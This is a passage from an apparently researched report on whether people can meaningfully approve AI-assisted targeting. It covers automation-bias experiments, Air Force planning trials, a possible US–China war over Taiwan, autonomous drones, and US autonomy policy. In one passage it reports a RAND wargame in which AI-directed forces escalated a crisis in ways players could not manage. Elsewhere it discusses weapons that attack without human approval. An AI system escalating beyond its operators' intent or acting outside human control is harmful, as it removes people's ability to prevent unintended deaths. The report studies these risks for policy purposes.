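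Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of these rounds and civilians in 9.0 per cent. Both figures include rounds in which the AI was right, so they understate how often people followed the advice when it was wrong. The researchers estimate that rate at about 8 per cent for cadets and about 18 per cent for civilians, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, but this figure is probably much too high. The researchers counted people as following advice only if they changed their answer. The totals suggest that someone who started with the right answer and kept it when the AI agreed was counted as rejecting the AI. Rejecting correct advice that often would be a serious fault, since it can also kill people, and the researchers give the *Vincennes* crew as an example.

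Of the people tested in these experiments, the cadets most resemble officers who approve targets, and they did better than the public. Their study of military technology and AI may have helped, but other factors could also explain the difference. The cadets volunteered (fewer than half of those invited finished the survey), and they answered three years after the civilians, when AI tools were far more familiar. They were also much better at recognizing the aircraft, getting 77 per cent correct in practice against the civilians' 52 per cent. The gap between the groups remained after adjusting for practice scores, but without a group of untrained cadets for comparison, it is impossible to tell how much of it was due to training.

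### A robot that answered at random

Participants deferred most to a machine in two simulations of drone strikes. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) tested 135 students in a laboratory and 423 American adults online. In each of 12 rounds, a participant saw eight aerial images for 0.65 seconds each, marked with a symbol for enemies or for civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which symbol it had.

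A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. The participant could change his answer, then chose whether to fire a missile. He had no time limit, but did not learn during the exercise whether he or the robot had been right. No group worked without the robot, so each person's own first answer serves as the comparison.

| | Students | Online adults |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
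| Answers changed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Answers correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

After the robot disagreed with them, online participants did worse than chance. The robot's appearance made little difference. Participants changed their answers 67.9 per cent of the time with a talking humanoid and 65.1 per cent with a machine that displayed its answer in a text box, which is closer to what an officer sees on a targeting screen. They were somewhat less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse, so advice to kill influenced them less than advice to hold fire.

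Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust. Participants rated the robot as more capable than themselves, even though it had warned them that it could be wrong. But the experiment gave them little chance to discover how unreliable it was. A person who is right 70% of the time and a machine that is right 90% of the time would disagree in about four of 12 rounds if their errors were unrelated. The random robot disagreed in six, and few people would notice the difference. Deferring to a machine that was right 90% of the time would have improved participants' results. Their mistake was to assume without evidence that the robot was good. An officer who seldom learns whether the people he approved for attack were militants could make the same mistake for months.

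People do not always describe themselves as so trusting. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a 2025 field study of advice on moral decisions in the military, no participant with a robot adviser mentioned following it blindly. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." These participants were judging what was right, while Holbrook's were recalling what they had seen, and people may defer more readily on facts. Self-reports are also weaker evidence than a record of whether participants changed their decisions.

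### The Air Force's DASH trials

In these experiments the researchers decided how often the machine would be wrong. The Air Force's 2025 DASH trials (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming) instead tried to measure how often working software and people made mistakes. The Air Force claimed that the software in the first trial made planning seven times faster without making more mistakes than people did.

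The second trial took place in Las Vegas in the summer. Six companies and one Air Force team had two weeks to build tools that matched weapons to targets. The organizers compared battle management crews that used the tools with crews that didn't. The third trial, in September, brought in Canadian and British operators and covered more complicated plans, such as planning a bomber's route along with the tankers and jamming it needs.

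| | People alone | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Second trial, speed | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds |
| Second trial, validity | "on par" with the software | 70% for one tool |
| Third trial, speed | about 19 minutes | under a minute |
| Third trial, validity | 48% | 97% for the best tool |

Accounts of the second trial differ in tone. Henley's official account, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, stresses that the software was as accurate as people. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports that Major General Robert Claude told reporters some of the machine's plans would not have worked. Both can be true if people's plans were often flawed too. Claude said the software's errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong sensor for the weather, and he blamed them on the two-week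 deadline.

The 97 per cent in the third trial is impressive, but it is the best tool's result, while the 48 per cent is the figure for people in general. Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, does not give the number of operators or explain who judged the plans and by what standard. The simulation also could not fully include weather, so organizers added its effects by hand, for example by closing an airfield. Such a trial was less likely to expose the sort of error Claude had described.

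The published DASH figures compare people and machines as planners. They do not show how many bad machine plans an operator caught before approving one, which is what a supporter of human approval most needs to know. Checking could be quick. If 70 per cent of machine plans are valid and an operator needs two minutes (an invented figure) to check each, he will find a valid one in about three minutes on average, while staff needed 16 minutes to write three plans. But this assumes he can recognize a bad plan. People whose own plans were valid less than half the time may not be good at that, although spotting a flaw in someone else's plan is often easier than avoiding one in your own.

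Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. No operator can compare that many plans, so the software will have to rank them, and the operator will probably choose from the top of the list. Cummings and Guerlain decided to leave out this kind of help.

### What improves checking

**Training** was associated with the largest measured difference, ten percentage points between cadets and civilians, though other factors may explain part of that gap. Horowitz and Kahn found something similar among people who had done poorly in the practice rounds. When those with little background in AI changed an answer on an algorithm's advice, the change was right about half the time, compared with nearly 70 per cent for those with the most background. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* recommends qualification standards for users,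 but its study of Airbus and Boeing cockpits found that interfaces contribute to automation bias even in highly trained pilots.

Participants in the aircraft and drone experiments all judged before seeing the machine's answer, which is often suggested and makes the machine's influence visible. Holbrook's participants still changed most of their answers when the robot disagreed. No group saw the machine's answer first, so these studies don't measure how much the order helped. Holbrook and colleagues point to an experiment on planning healthy meals in which making people think harder before they relied on an AI reduced overtrust. They suggest a compulsory pause before the advice appears, or showing it only on request, but did not test either.

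A judgment that someone makes before seeing the machine's answer may also be less independent than it seems. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023) reports three experiments in which people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors after the researchers took it away. An analyst who has used the same software for a year might therefore repeat its mistakes before seeing its answer.

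The evidence on displaying uncertainty is mixed. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the adviser was described as thoroughly tested and 4.6 per cent when it was described as still in testing. The comparable civilians changed theirs at nearly the same rate in both cases (11.7 and 11.4 per cent). The cadets' response is useful only if the description is accurate, and in the experiment it was not, because both kinds of advice were wrong equally often. A general warning had little effect on Holbrook's participants. None of these studies tested a confidence score for each target, which targeting software tends to display.

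More time helps reviewers only if they have something to examine. In the harder rounds of Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, participants were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to change their answers on AI advice. Those rounds gave participants less time and also obscured the aircraft more, so the effect of time alone is unknown. Holbrook's participants had unlimited time but still deferred, because they could no longer see the image they needed.

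This fits a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which Kahn and colleagues cite. Romeo and Conti found that the most effective designs got people to verify the machine's output independently. They also found that some explanations of the output made misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who knew little about AI.

### From students to combat

Some features of the experiments probably made people perform worse than they would at work. Holbrook's participants could not call up the image again or ask a colleague, and the researchers wrote that their task did not resemble real military procedures. A trained analyst with a second sensor should catch more errors than a student relying on memory.

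Other features of the experiments probably make people look better. The advice was wrong about half the time in the aircraft experiment, and fielded software should be wrong much less often. A review by Lyell and Coiera, also cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. An officer who has approved 99 correct targets in a row has little reason to study the hundredth. In the launcher example, better software could therefore turn an independent reviewer into one who usually agrees with it.

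Participants in the aircraft and drone experiments also committed to an answer before they heard the machine's, while an officer working through a list of proposed targets usually sees the machine's label first. The participants were not under fire or under pressure from superiors to find more targets. The experiments covered only wrong advice that people accepted, so they could not measure what happens when software fails to flag something, such as a school that a database still lists as a barracks.

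People who are unsure tend to move towards the machine's answer whether or not it is right. This tendency appeared in experiments with paper tables, online surveys and a life-sized robot, and it matches what the Patriot crew did in 2003, so it is better supported than the percentages, which should not be applied to combat. It is harder to judge from cadets how strongly experienced officers do this, and Kahn and colleagues call for the same test on sergeants, mid-career officers and whole teams.

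## A war between the United States and China over Taiwan

Nobody has fought a war like the one the United States and China might fight over Taiwan, so the evidence about it comes from wargames, plans and doctrine. The claim that conventional war leaves time for a person to approve or reject strikes would be hardest to sustain in such a war, because the two sides could face fast missiles, thousands of targets and jammed communications links in the same week.

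The best-known game is CSIS's *The First Battle of the Next War* (2023), which simulated a Chinese invasion 24 times. In most runs the United States, Taiwan and Japan defeated the invasion, but they lost dozens of ships, hundreds of aircraft and tens of thousands of service members. Each team gave orders for three and a half days at a time, according to Vermilion China's *CSIS Wargame Analysis*, so the game could not show how long an officer takes to approve a strike. *Swarms over the Strait* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security, used a tabletop exercise to work out how each side might use drones, and concluded that China was better placed to use them than the United States or Taiwan. These games give an idea of the conditions staffs would face, but they don't show how well staffs would make decisions.

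### What would be different

In *Hellscape for Taiwan*, a CNAS plan for defending the island, Pettyjohn and Campbell (2026) expect an invasion to begin in space and on computer networks. China would try to blind Taiwan's satellites, cut its digital networks and jam navigation signals. Soon afterwards it would launch thousands of air and missile strikes on aircraft, ships, launchers, radars and headquarters. The Washington Times (2023) reported that the CSIS war game always opened with a bombardment that destroyed most of Taiwan's navy and air force within hours. American officers in Hawaii might lose the pictures they need to review targets, even if they were safe themselves.

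Many of the targets would also move. China has more than 140 major surface warships, and it plans to requisition civilian vessels to carry supplies. Taiwan's missile launchers would drive away after firing. But an invasion would be slow. The strait is about 170 kilometres wide, so a ship sailing at 20 knots needs about four and a half hours to cross it. Pettyjohn and Campbell cite an estimate that China's amphibious ships can land 19,000 troops in one trip. The ships would have to make the trip many times.

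In June 2024 Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands US forces in the region, said he wanted to turn the Taiwan Strait into an "unmanned hellscape". Taipei Times (2024) reported that thousands of uncrewed submarines, ships and aircraft would flood the area as soon as a Chinese invasion fleet moved, giving American and allied forces time to assemble. Pettyjohn and Campbell think the idea suits Taiwan better. American drones would have to come from farther away unless US troops were stationed on the island, and longer-range drones are more expensive, so there would be fewer of them. Their version uses tens of thousands of drones in four zones, starting 80 kilometres from the coast.

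### Ten thousand targets a day

Suppose that one side's sensors and software identify 10,000 possible targets a day, ten times as many as American forces struck on the first day against Iran, and that each needs a 20-minute review. The calculation used for the Iran campaign (10,000 × 20 ÷ 1,440) gives about 139 teams at work at any moment, or 834 people with the same shifts and team size. The US military could find that many people if it trained them before the war. If analysts had already examined 6,000 of the targets in peacetime and nothing about them had changed, 56 teams could review the other 4,000.

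An interruption would cause more trouble than the average load. If a cyberattack stopped all review for six hours, 2,500 targets would pile up. A staff with 153 teams, a tenth more than the average load requires, would take about 59 hours to clear them, and by then many of the ships and launchers on the list would have moved. The staff would have to discard old entries or shorten its reviews. A headquarters that wants to keep 20-minute reviews throughout such a war therefore needs spare reviewers and probably a second site where they can work.

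### Fixed bases

Human approval is easiest to preserve for strikes on fixed bases, because planners on both sides have years to choose aim points and estimate the harm to people nearby. Political concerns would probably delay the final American decision more than technical ones, since a president would want time to consider striking the mainland of a nuclear power.

Strikes on air bases in mainland China could often wait, too. Mark Cancian, a retired Marine colonel who worked on the CSIS game, told FlightGlobal that sinking China's amphibious fleet should come first, because China cannot land troops without it.

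The danger is that a strike relies on an outdated target record, as at the school in Minab, and planners who wait until the war starts to recheck their records may no longer have a satellite to do it with. *The Autonomous Arsenal in Defense of Taiwan*, a report from Harvard's Belfer Center on the Pentagon's programme to buy thousands of cheap autonomous systems, assumes that intelligence would give Washington sufficient warning of a Chinese attack. Twenty analysts, each checking one site an hour, could use that warning to recheck a hypothetical list of 3,000 sites in about 19 working days.

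### Ships on the move

A ship's reported position goes out of date while a weapon flies towards it. Suppose a ship 80 kilometres from the launcher is sailing at 10 metres a second, about 20 knots, in an unknown direction. The table shows how far it could travel by the time the weapon arrives, with and without a five-minute human review before launch. The weapons' speeds are approximate.

| Weapon | Flight or travel time | Ship's movement without review | Ship's movement with review | Increase in the area to search |
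|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise missile, 240 m/s | 5.6 minutes | 3.3 km | 6.3 km | 3.6 times |
| Propeller drone, 50 m/s | 27 minutes | 16 km | 19 km | 1.4 times |
| Drone boat, 15 m/s | 89 minutes | 53 km | 56 km | 1.1 times |

The five-minute review makes little difference for the slow weapons. A propeller drone has to search for its ship mainly because the flight takes 27 minutes, and firing without approval would not shorten the flight. The review matters more for the missile, but only if the attacker loses sight of the ship. If a radar aircraft tracks the ship during the review, the crew can launch at the ship's latest position.

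Pettyjohn and Campbell advise Taiwan not to count on such tracking. Picking out the valuable ships in a fleet takes live tracks and long-range communications, which jamming would disrupt. Finding the fleet is much easier. A balloon or high-flying drone over Taiwan could report the fleet's rough position, speed and heading, and small underwater drones could send short bursts of data. Pettyjohn and Campbell therefore propose that, between 80 and 40 kilometres offshore, Taiwan stop choosing among ships and send weapons that "engage any ship that they encounter".

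A commander can approve an attack of this kind in advance, without approving each target, by deciding that a fleet is crossing and that drones may attack ships in a certain area for the next two hours. How much the lack of individual approval matters depends on which other ships are in the area. Few neutral merchant ships would stay near an invasion, but China would probably surround its warships with militia craft that carry radar reflectors and transmit false radio signals. A simple radar seeker may also fail to distinguish a requisitioned ferry full of troops, which is a lawful target, from a hospital ship, which is not.

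Approving individual targets gets easier as the fleet approaches. In the last 5 kilometres, short-range drones would attack landing craft within sight of the shore. The fibre-optic drones used in Ukraine can fly well beyond that distance, and their pilots can watch the target until impact. So if Taiwan had enough pilots and cable, a person could still choose each target in the part of the battle closest to Taiwan, where attacks would be densest.

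### An incoming salvo

A captain facing several fast missiles at once has only seconds for each, so approving every shot is impractical. As with Aegis in its automatic mode, people can only set limits beforehand and stop the system if they see a mistake.

Faster decisions would not save every defender. Pettyjohn and Campbell expect ballistic missiles to overwhelm Taiwan's defences quickly, and want its forces to hide, disperse and harden their positions instead of trying to shoot most of the missiles down. How well American ships could stop Chinese missiles is also unclear, and Naval News' *CSIS Wargame* lists this among the questions the game raised.

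Deciding which targets not to spend interceptors on may matter more than speed. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a destroyer has 60 interceptors, fires two at each target, and faces 20 cruise missiles mixed with 60 cheap drones and decoys. If it fires at whatever comes first, it will run out after engaging 30 targets, and only seven or eight of those are likely to be cruise missiles. If it saves its interceptors for the cruise missiles and uses guns on the rest, it can engage all 20 missiles and still have 20 interceptors, though the guns would miss some of the drones. Software has to identify the cruise missiles during the attack, but the captain can decide hours earlier to reserve interceptors for them. Pettyjohn and Campbell's plan relies on Chinese crews failing at this. They expect mixed raids to leave so little time for telling missiles from decoys that the ships will fire at everything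 and run out of interceptors.

### Drones with no link

Human approval is hardest to get for drones that are cut off from their operators, and some would be cut off even without jamming. The Atlantic Council describes undersea drones that would work autonomously and keep silent to avoid detection. Pettyjohn and Campbell suggest that large ones could count passing ships as a mine does, letting some go by to raise the chance of hitting a valuable one, or compare a ship's sound and magnetism with stored patterns.

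A CNAS researcher quoted in The Maritime Executive's *Study* said that kamikaze drones could find an enemy vessel and "make the decision on their own", because ships have fairly distinct signatures. This is convincing for a destroyer but less so for a newly requisitioned ferry, which looks and sounds like any other ferry.

Nobody can recall these drones after launch. If the two governments agree to a ceasefire ten minutes later, a propeller drone without a receiver will keep looking for a ship. An underwater drone with a week's battery could sink a ship days into the ceasefire unless a timer disarms it. Approval at launch therefore means much more for a drone that searches for half an hour than for one that waits on the seabed.

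Estimates of how soon such weapons could be ready depend on what people expect them to do. In a report whose timeline ends in December 2024, the Belfer Center put fully autonomous weapons suited to Taiwan's defence at least five years away. It meant weapons that interpret a commander's intent and apply the law of armed conflict by themselves, and it warned that data from Chinese exercises is too limited to train them for a large war. A drone that attacks the fifth ship to pass overhead needs neither of these abilities, nor the data to train them. Weapons that attack without approval could therefore arrive years before weapons that can judge their targets. The Belfer Center also wants the Pentagon to put accuracy ahead of explanations that people can understand, since the necessary software is too complex to provide them. This makes sense for a drone that nobody can question in flight, but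 mistakes would be harder to investigate.

### China's position and its military writing

China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), submitted to the UN experts, proposes to ban "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulate "acceptable" ones. An unacceptable weapon

- carries enough explosive or other means to kill,
- works without human intervention or control during the entire task,
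- cannot be stopped once started,
- kills regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets, and
- learns by itself in ways that exceed human expectations.

An acceptable weapon may be highly autonomous, but it always remains under human control and people can suspend it at any time.

China's proposed ban would apply only to weapons with all five characteristics. Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026) calls this a remarkably narrow line, which leaves room for weapons that a person merely supervises. It is hard to think of an army that would want a weapon with the fourth characteristic. A ship-hunting drone without a receiver has the first three but lacks the last two, because it attacks only ships and does not learn. China would not ban this drone, but would not class it as acceptable either, because nobody can suspend it. The proposal provides no rule for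 weapons that are neither banned nor acceptable.

China's position has changed little since then. In October 2025 its Ministry of Foreign Affairs supported a binding treaty "when the conditions are mature", after states agree on what it would cover. The following month China (2025) called for a balance between military security needs and humanitarian concerns. That autumn, 156 states backed a UN resolution on the subject, while China abstained and the United States and Russia voted against it.

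Chinese military writing pays more attention to speed. CNAS (2021) reports that Chinese scholars have discussed a battlefield "singularity", the point where combat becomes too fast for people to control, and that some Americans call much the same thing "hyperwar". The Chinese military calls its planned transformation "intelligentized" warfare. An article in The Diplomat, summarized in CSET's *Machines in the Alleyways*, interprets this as handing battlefield decisions to AI so that forces can strike with minimal human oversight.

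These ideas seem closest to use in drone swarms. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the China Aerospace Studies Institute, a US Air Force research centre, judged China's thinking on swarms to be more mature than its thinking on teams of crewed and uncrewed aircraft, though China had fully realized neither. CNA's *PRC Concepts for UAV Swarms in Future Warfare* (2025) predicts that China could launch swarms against ships from land, sea or air, and notes that Chinese researchers search American defence publications for weaknesses in US drones.

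Chinese state military media mocked Paparo's plan, but many Chinese military experts take it seriously (Erickson, 2026). *Crossing a Hellscape* (Easton, 2026), the study behind that finding, lists the countermeasures those experts propose: laser weapons on ships, better intelligence and electronic warfare, and attacks on American supply lines. Analysts told the South China Morning Post that China could respond with larger swarms using advanced AI (Wang, 2024).

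Not all of this should be read as doctrine. A scholar who predicts that war will become too fast for humans to control isn't necessarily recommending it, and most of these accounts are American summaries of Chinese texts. But the experts' proposals still matter for human approval, because if China improves its electronic warfare to defeat American drones, the United States will have another reason to build drones that don't need a link to an operator.

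### The side that waits

The competition argument is that whichever side waits for human approval will lose. A 2020 article from the Sasakawa Peace Foundation in Japan says that the side that fields many autonomous systems and decides at machine speed will have an overwhelming advantage, so it will be extremely difficult to stop countries from using them. Each government may then delegate decisions to machines because it expects the other to, even if both would prefer that neither did. CNAS warned in 2021 that competitive pressure could make handing control to machines seem necessary despite the risks.

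The argument is right about some duels. Suppose two ships detect each other at the same moment, and one fires as soon as its software decides while the other waits for an officer. The slower ship loses its chance to fire only if

its review time > the enemy's decision time + the flight time of the enemy's missile.

If the enemy takes 10 seconds to decide to fire and its missile covers 80 kilometres at 240 metres a second, the ship that decides more slowly has 343 seconds before the missile arrives. It can spend three minutes on a review and still fire. If the missile flies at 850 metres a second, the ship has only 104 seconds and may be lost before it finishes the same review.

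Over a whole campaign, though, a shortage of weapons, rather than slow decisions, often limits how fast a force can strike. Wargames cited by the Belfer Center suggest that the United States could run out of long-range munitions within the first week. In the CSIS game, the Long-Range Anti-Ship Missile was especially useful but in short supply. If a force fired its entire stock of 1,000 such missiles in seven days, each at a separate target, it would fire about 143 a day, or one every ten minutes. Two review teams could then spend 20 minutes on each target. Strikes with the weapons a force most needs to conserve are thus the easiest to review properly. Bombers also have to fly back, reload and return, which gives staffs hours to examine the next targets.

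Firing without review also wastes missiles. If four in ten contacts are decoys, a force that fires at everything sends 600 of its 1,000 missiles at real ships. A reviewer who catches half of the decoys and never rejects a real ship raises that number to 750, as long as there are enough other contacts to fire at. The review is worthwhile unless the delay makes more than a fifth of those 750 missiles miss. This argument is persuasive for missiles that cost millions of dollars, but weak against the plan for cheap drones, because Pettyjohn and Campbell deliberately accept waste. They estimate that a raid by 100 drones and 50 cruise missiles flying without updates could damage about ten ships, but that the drones alone would hit only two or three.

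The competition argument for automation is therefore strongest for air defence and for cheap drones that operators cannot reach over a communications link. It gives little reason to remove people from decisions to fire scarce missiles or strike fixed bases, and a government could keep human approval for those decisions while delegating the others to machines.

### Escalation at machine speed

The speed of autonomous weapons can also start or widen a war that neither government intended. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes the fear of such "flash wars".

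The research organisation RAND tested this in a wargame it published in 2020. *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), an interview with the lead researcher, Yuna Wong, describes a scenario in which China was the dominant power, the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to counterbalance it, and all sides had AI and autonomous systems. The crisis took place around Japan, not Taiwan.

According to the Sasakawa Peace Foundation's account, the Japanese and American teams held an exercise near the disputed Senkaku Islands with their ships' missile defences set to fully autonomous, and China only watched. China's AI then directed one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The Americans saw no point in this, and the blockade failed. China turned to unrestricted submarine operations and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. When Japan and the United States sent aircraft and other forces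 to hunt the submarines, China shot down their uncrewed aircraft. Japan and the United States responded by sinking a crewed Chinese submarine, which caused the first deaths. China fired missiles at their fleets, which took casualties and withdrew. The American team said it would have considered attacking China's aircraft carriers next.

Wong said that the machines escalated in ways people did not expect and could not manage, and that the game changed once people had died. In its summary of the study, RAND concludes that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. But in the published sequence of moves, misunderstanding seems to have mattered at least as much as speed. The Americans could not tell what an AI-directed blockade was meant to achieve, and China may have thought that destroying uncrewed machines carried little risk. People decided to sink the submarine, so requiring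 human approval would not have prevented the first deaths.

In the game, Japan and the United States mostly left decisions to people and sent machines into danger, which RAND considered the less escalatory arrangement. But this let China decide when to escalate, and China ended the game by declaring victory. A single game with one group of players can't establish how often either would happen, but it does make it harder to claim that human approval has no drawbacks, or that delegating decisions to machines simply makes a country safer.

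Players also changed their systems' level of autonomy to show resolve. A real captain might do the same as a warning. RAND expects machines to be worse than people at understanding such signals, especially attempts to calm a crisis, so an opponent's software might treat the warning as preparation for an attack.

Participants in a tabletop game by CNAS and the Hoover Institution concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt safety rules for uncrewed ships and aircraft even if China refuses or breaks them, Breaking Defense reported. They thought the rules would reduce the risk of accidents and of escalation driven by algorithms. Their advice concerns drones that meet before a war, when avoiding a collision matters more than firing first.

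The Belfer Center considers a blockade China's most likely strategy, and it doubts that the United States would use fully autonomous weapons against one. Because of the risk of escalation, leaders would probably limit autonomous systems to tasks such as gathering intelligence and laying smart mines. But a blockade could still lead to fast, large-scale fighting. In CSIS's *Report Launch* (2025), Cancian said that many scenarios in a newer game about a blockade had led to huge convoy battles. Commanders who had approved every shot for weeks might then have only a few hours to decide which ships should start firing automatically.

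## United States rules on human judgment, 2012 to 2026

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, dates from 2012 and has never required a person to approve each strike. Under Pentagon rules, an American captain may set a ship's guns to fire automatically, and a commander may send out drones to find their own targets if senior officials have approved the drones for that use. Officials often give a different impression. In June 2026, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, spoke of "keeping human judgment at the center of every targeting decision", in a statement quoted in a Bloomberg report that NDTV republished.

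### What the directive asks for

The Department of Defense requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The requirement does not specify who must judge what, or when. In a 2018 paper, the US government explained that no single level of judgment suits every weapon and situation, and that exercising judgment does not require manual control. A commander can exercise judgment by deciding where, when and why to use a weapon.

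Suppose a commander wants to destroy the tanks in a valley. A pilot could confirm each tank on a screen, or the commander could establish that civilians have left and send drones to attack any tank they find there in the next half hour. Both arrangements could meet the standard. Sending the same drones over a town full of lorries and tractors probably would not, unless someone had judged how well the software distinguishes those vehicles from tanks. The directive does not define this boundary, so officials have to set it for each weapon.

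Human Rights Watch called the 2023 version an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks of autonomous weapons, and many campaigners want a rule that demands "meaningful human control" instead. One reason for the flexible wording is that a rule requiring approval of every shot would have made Phalanx useless against the fastest missiles. But the flexibility also means that outsiders can hardly ever show that the Pentagon has broken the policy.

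Some other requirements are more specific. The controls must show operators which actions they perform and which the system performs, and how to switch functions on and off. The armed services must certify that operators are trained to exercise judgment, and testers must try the weapon against an enemy who adapts. The experiments on automation bias tried to measure how many of the machine's mistakes operators catch, but none of these rules sets a minimum. The directive also defines an acceptable failure rate loosely. Designers must reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives, which the directive specifies doesn't mean avoiding all risk by never attacking.

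### The senior review

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before any unit may use them in operations. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (the second-highest officer in the armed forces) must approve both times. The third approval comes from the under secretary for research before development and from the under secretary for acquisition before use. A working group of lawyers, testers, AI specialists and military staff advises these officials.

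| What they check | Before development | Before use |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design allows for it in the way planners expect to use the weapon | Demonstrations have shown that the controls, training and doctrine allow for it |
| Time and area | The weapon stays within the limits its operators intend, or else breaks off or asks for input | No separate check; the general testing rules cover it |
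| Reliability | Plans for realistic tests exist | Tests have assessed performance, and engineers can quickly correct unintended behaviour |
| Failures and tampering | The design limits their likelihood and effects | Protections are in place, and someone monitors changes in data and surroundings |
| Law | A preliminary legal review is complete | A full legal review is complete |

The officials approve a type of weapon and its intended use, so their decision may come years before anyone launches one. The weapon needs a new review if a military service later changes its algorithms, targets or operating environment so much that the approval no longer covers it.

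Several kinds of weapon are exempt from the senior review but still undergo ordinary testing and legal checks. The examples below follow from the directive's text, but officials could classify a particular weapon differently.

| System | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Drone that attacks only what its pilot has locked onto | No | It is semi-autonomous |
| The same drone with an added mode for finding its own targets | Yes | One autonomous mode is enough, even if crews seldom use it |
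| Phalanx on a crewed ship, under supervision | No | It defends people against attacks that leave little time or come in large numbers |
| Supervised gun on an uncrewed ship, firing at drones | No | A separate exemption covers the defence of uncrewed vehicles and vessels |
| Supervised gun that selects and fires at soldiers near a base | Yes | The exemptions for defence cover only equipment as targets |
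| Software that ranks targets for an officer | No | It is not a weapon system |

The exemption for ship and base defence covers "time-critical or saturation attacks", in which human review is most likely to lead to the loss of a ship. The exemption for uncrewed vehicles is looser because it has no condition on time or numbers.

Limiting these exemptions to equipment does not keep people safe, because equipment such as an aircraft may have a crew. A Patriot battery defending a base in a supervised automatic mode would probably qualify for the exemption today, yet in 2003 a Patriot system misidentified a Tornado jet with two men aboard as a missile. The directive addresses such errors through testing and training, but it does not require anyone to check a target's identity against a second source before firing.

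Commanders in the field can't lift a restriction on their own. If an American drone is approved only for targets that a pilot has chosen and jamming cuts its links, the commander needs new approval before modifying it to search for targets by itself. This requirement could matter more in a war over Taiwan than the wording about human judgment, because it would prevent a staff under pressure from changing a weapon's category overnight.

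To avoid the delay, any of the officials who conduct the senior review may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive it "in cases of urgent military need". The general requirement for human judgment still applies, as does the duty to test the weapon and review its legality. The text sets no time limit on a waiver and doesn't define urgent need, though a war in which links fail every day would presumably count.

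### Ten years without a full review

Nobody outside the government knows how strict the senior review is, because the Pentagon has disclosed almost nothing about it. In 2019 a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to go through it. FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp* reported that Michael Horowitz, who co-authored the experiment on identifying aircraft, confirmed shortly before the 2023 revision that no part of the department had yet triggered the full process. He was then directing the Pentagon office that handles the policy.

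One explanation is that the services had not tried to build such weapons. They may also have designed weapons to fit the exemptions, or avoided ideas they expected the reviewers to reject. If the review discouraged a reckless project before anyone proposed it, the policy worked but left no record. There would also be no record if a service added a confirmation button to avoid a review and then trained operators to press it immediately.

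Horowitz called the 2023 revision "not a major policy change" and stressed that the directive does not prohibit any particular weapon, Breaking Defense reported. After the revision, the Pentagon stopped answering questions about its weapon reviews. A spokesperson said it could not comment on the review of any particular system, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). The Pentagon has fair reasons to keep a weapon's abilities secret, but an enemy would learn very little from a yearly total of approvals, rejections and waivers.

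The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed officials working on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including tools that identify targets. The audit, published on 14 October 2026, asked whether they followed six principles for responsible AI from a 2021 Pentagon memo. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the principles, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the project after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Most had taken at least first steps towards following the principles, and some projects were at an early stage.

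These answers suggest that the Pentagon has too few people for the work. The division that helps teach staff about the principles had permission to hire ten people in 2023 but had filled only three posts by February 2026, and the auditors thought it was unlikely to fill the rest. If those three people divided 300 projects among themselves, each project would get little more than two working days a year. The answers do not show that anyone broke Directive 3000.09, since the principles are not binding and many AI projects are not weapons.

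### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

Doctrine covers how staffs choose targets and decide to attack them, which the directive leaves out. The Joint Staff approved a new version of its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it. The new version is unclassified, but the latest public version dates from 2018, so most of what is known about the new one comes from Bloomberg's account in June.

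The passage about AI initiating actions while people monitor comes from a new chapter on the future, which also says that the speed of war and rivals' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". Bloomberg called the document the most explicit sign so far of the Pentagon's focus on removing people from life-and-death decisions.

The passage is ambiguous because the doctrine seems to define "human in the loop" by who starts an action, which blurs the question of who approves the attack. If software sends a drone to look at a suspicious truck and an officer then approves the strike, AI has initiated an action, but a human is still in the loop as most people use the phrase. If the software fires unless the officer objects, the officer is on the loop. The reference to completely autonomous systems is clearer, but it only describes something the military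 may need and does not authorize any weapon.

The same document warns the military to "exercise caution to avoid over-reliance on AI output without human oversight". An appendix says automation is no substitute for human thinking, and the doctrine holds commanders responsible for obeying the law of war whatever tools they use. It also calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on decisions made with AI, but does not include them.

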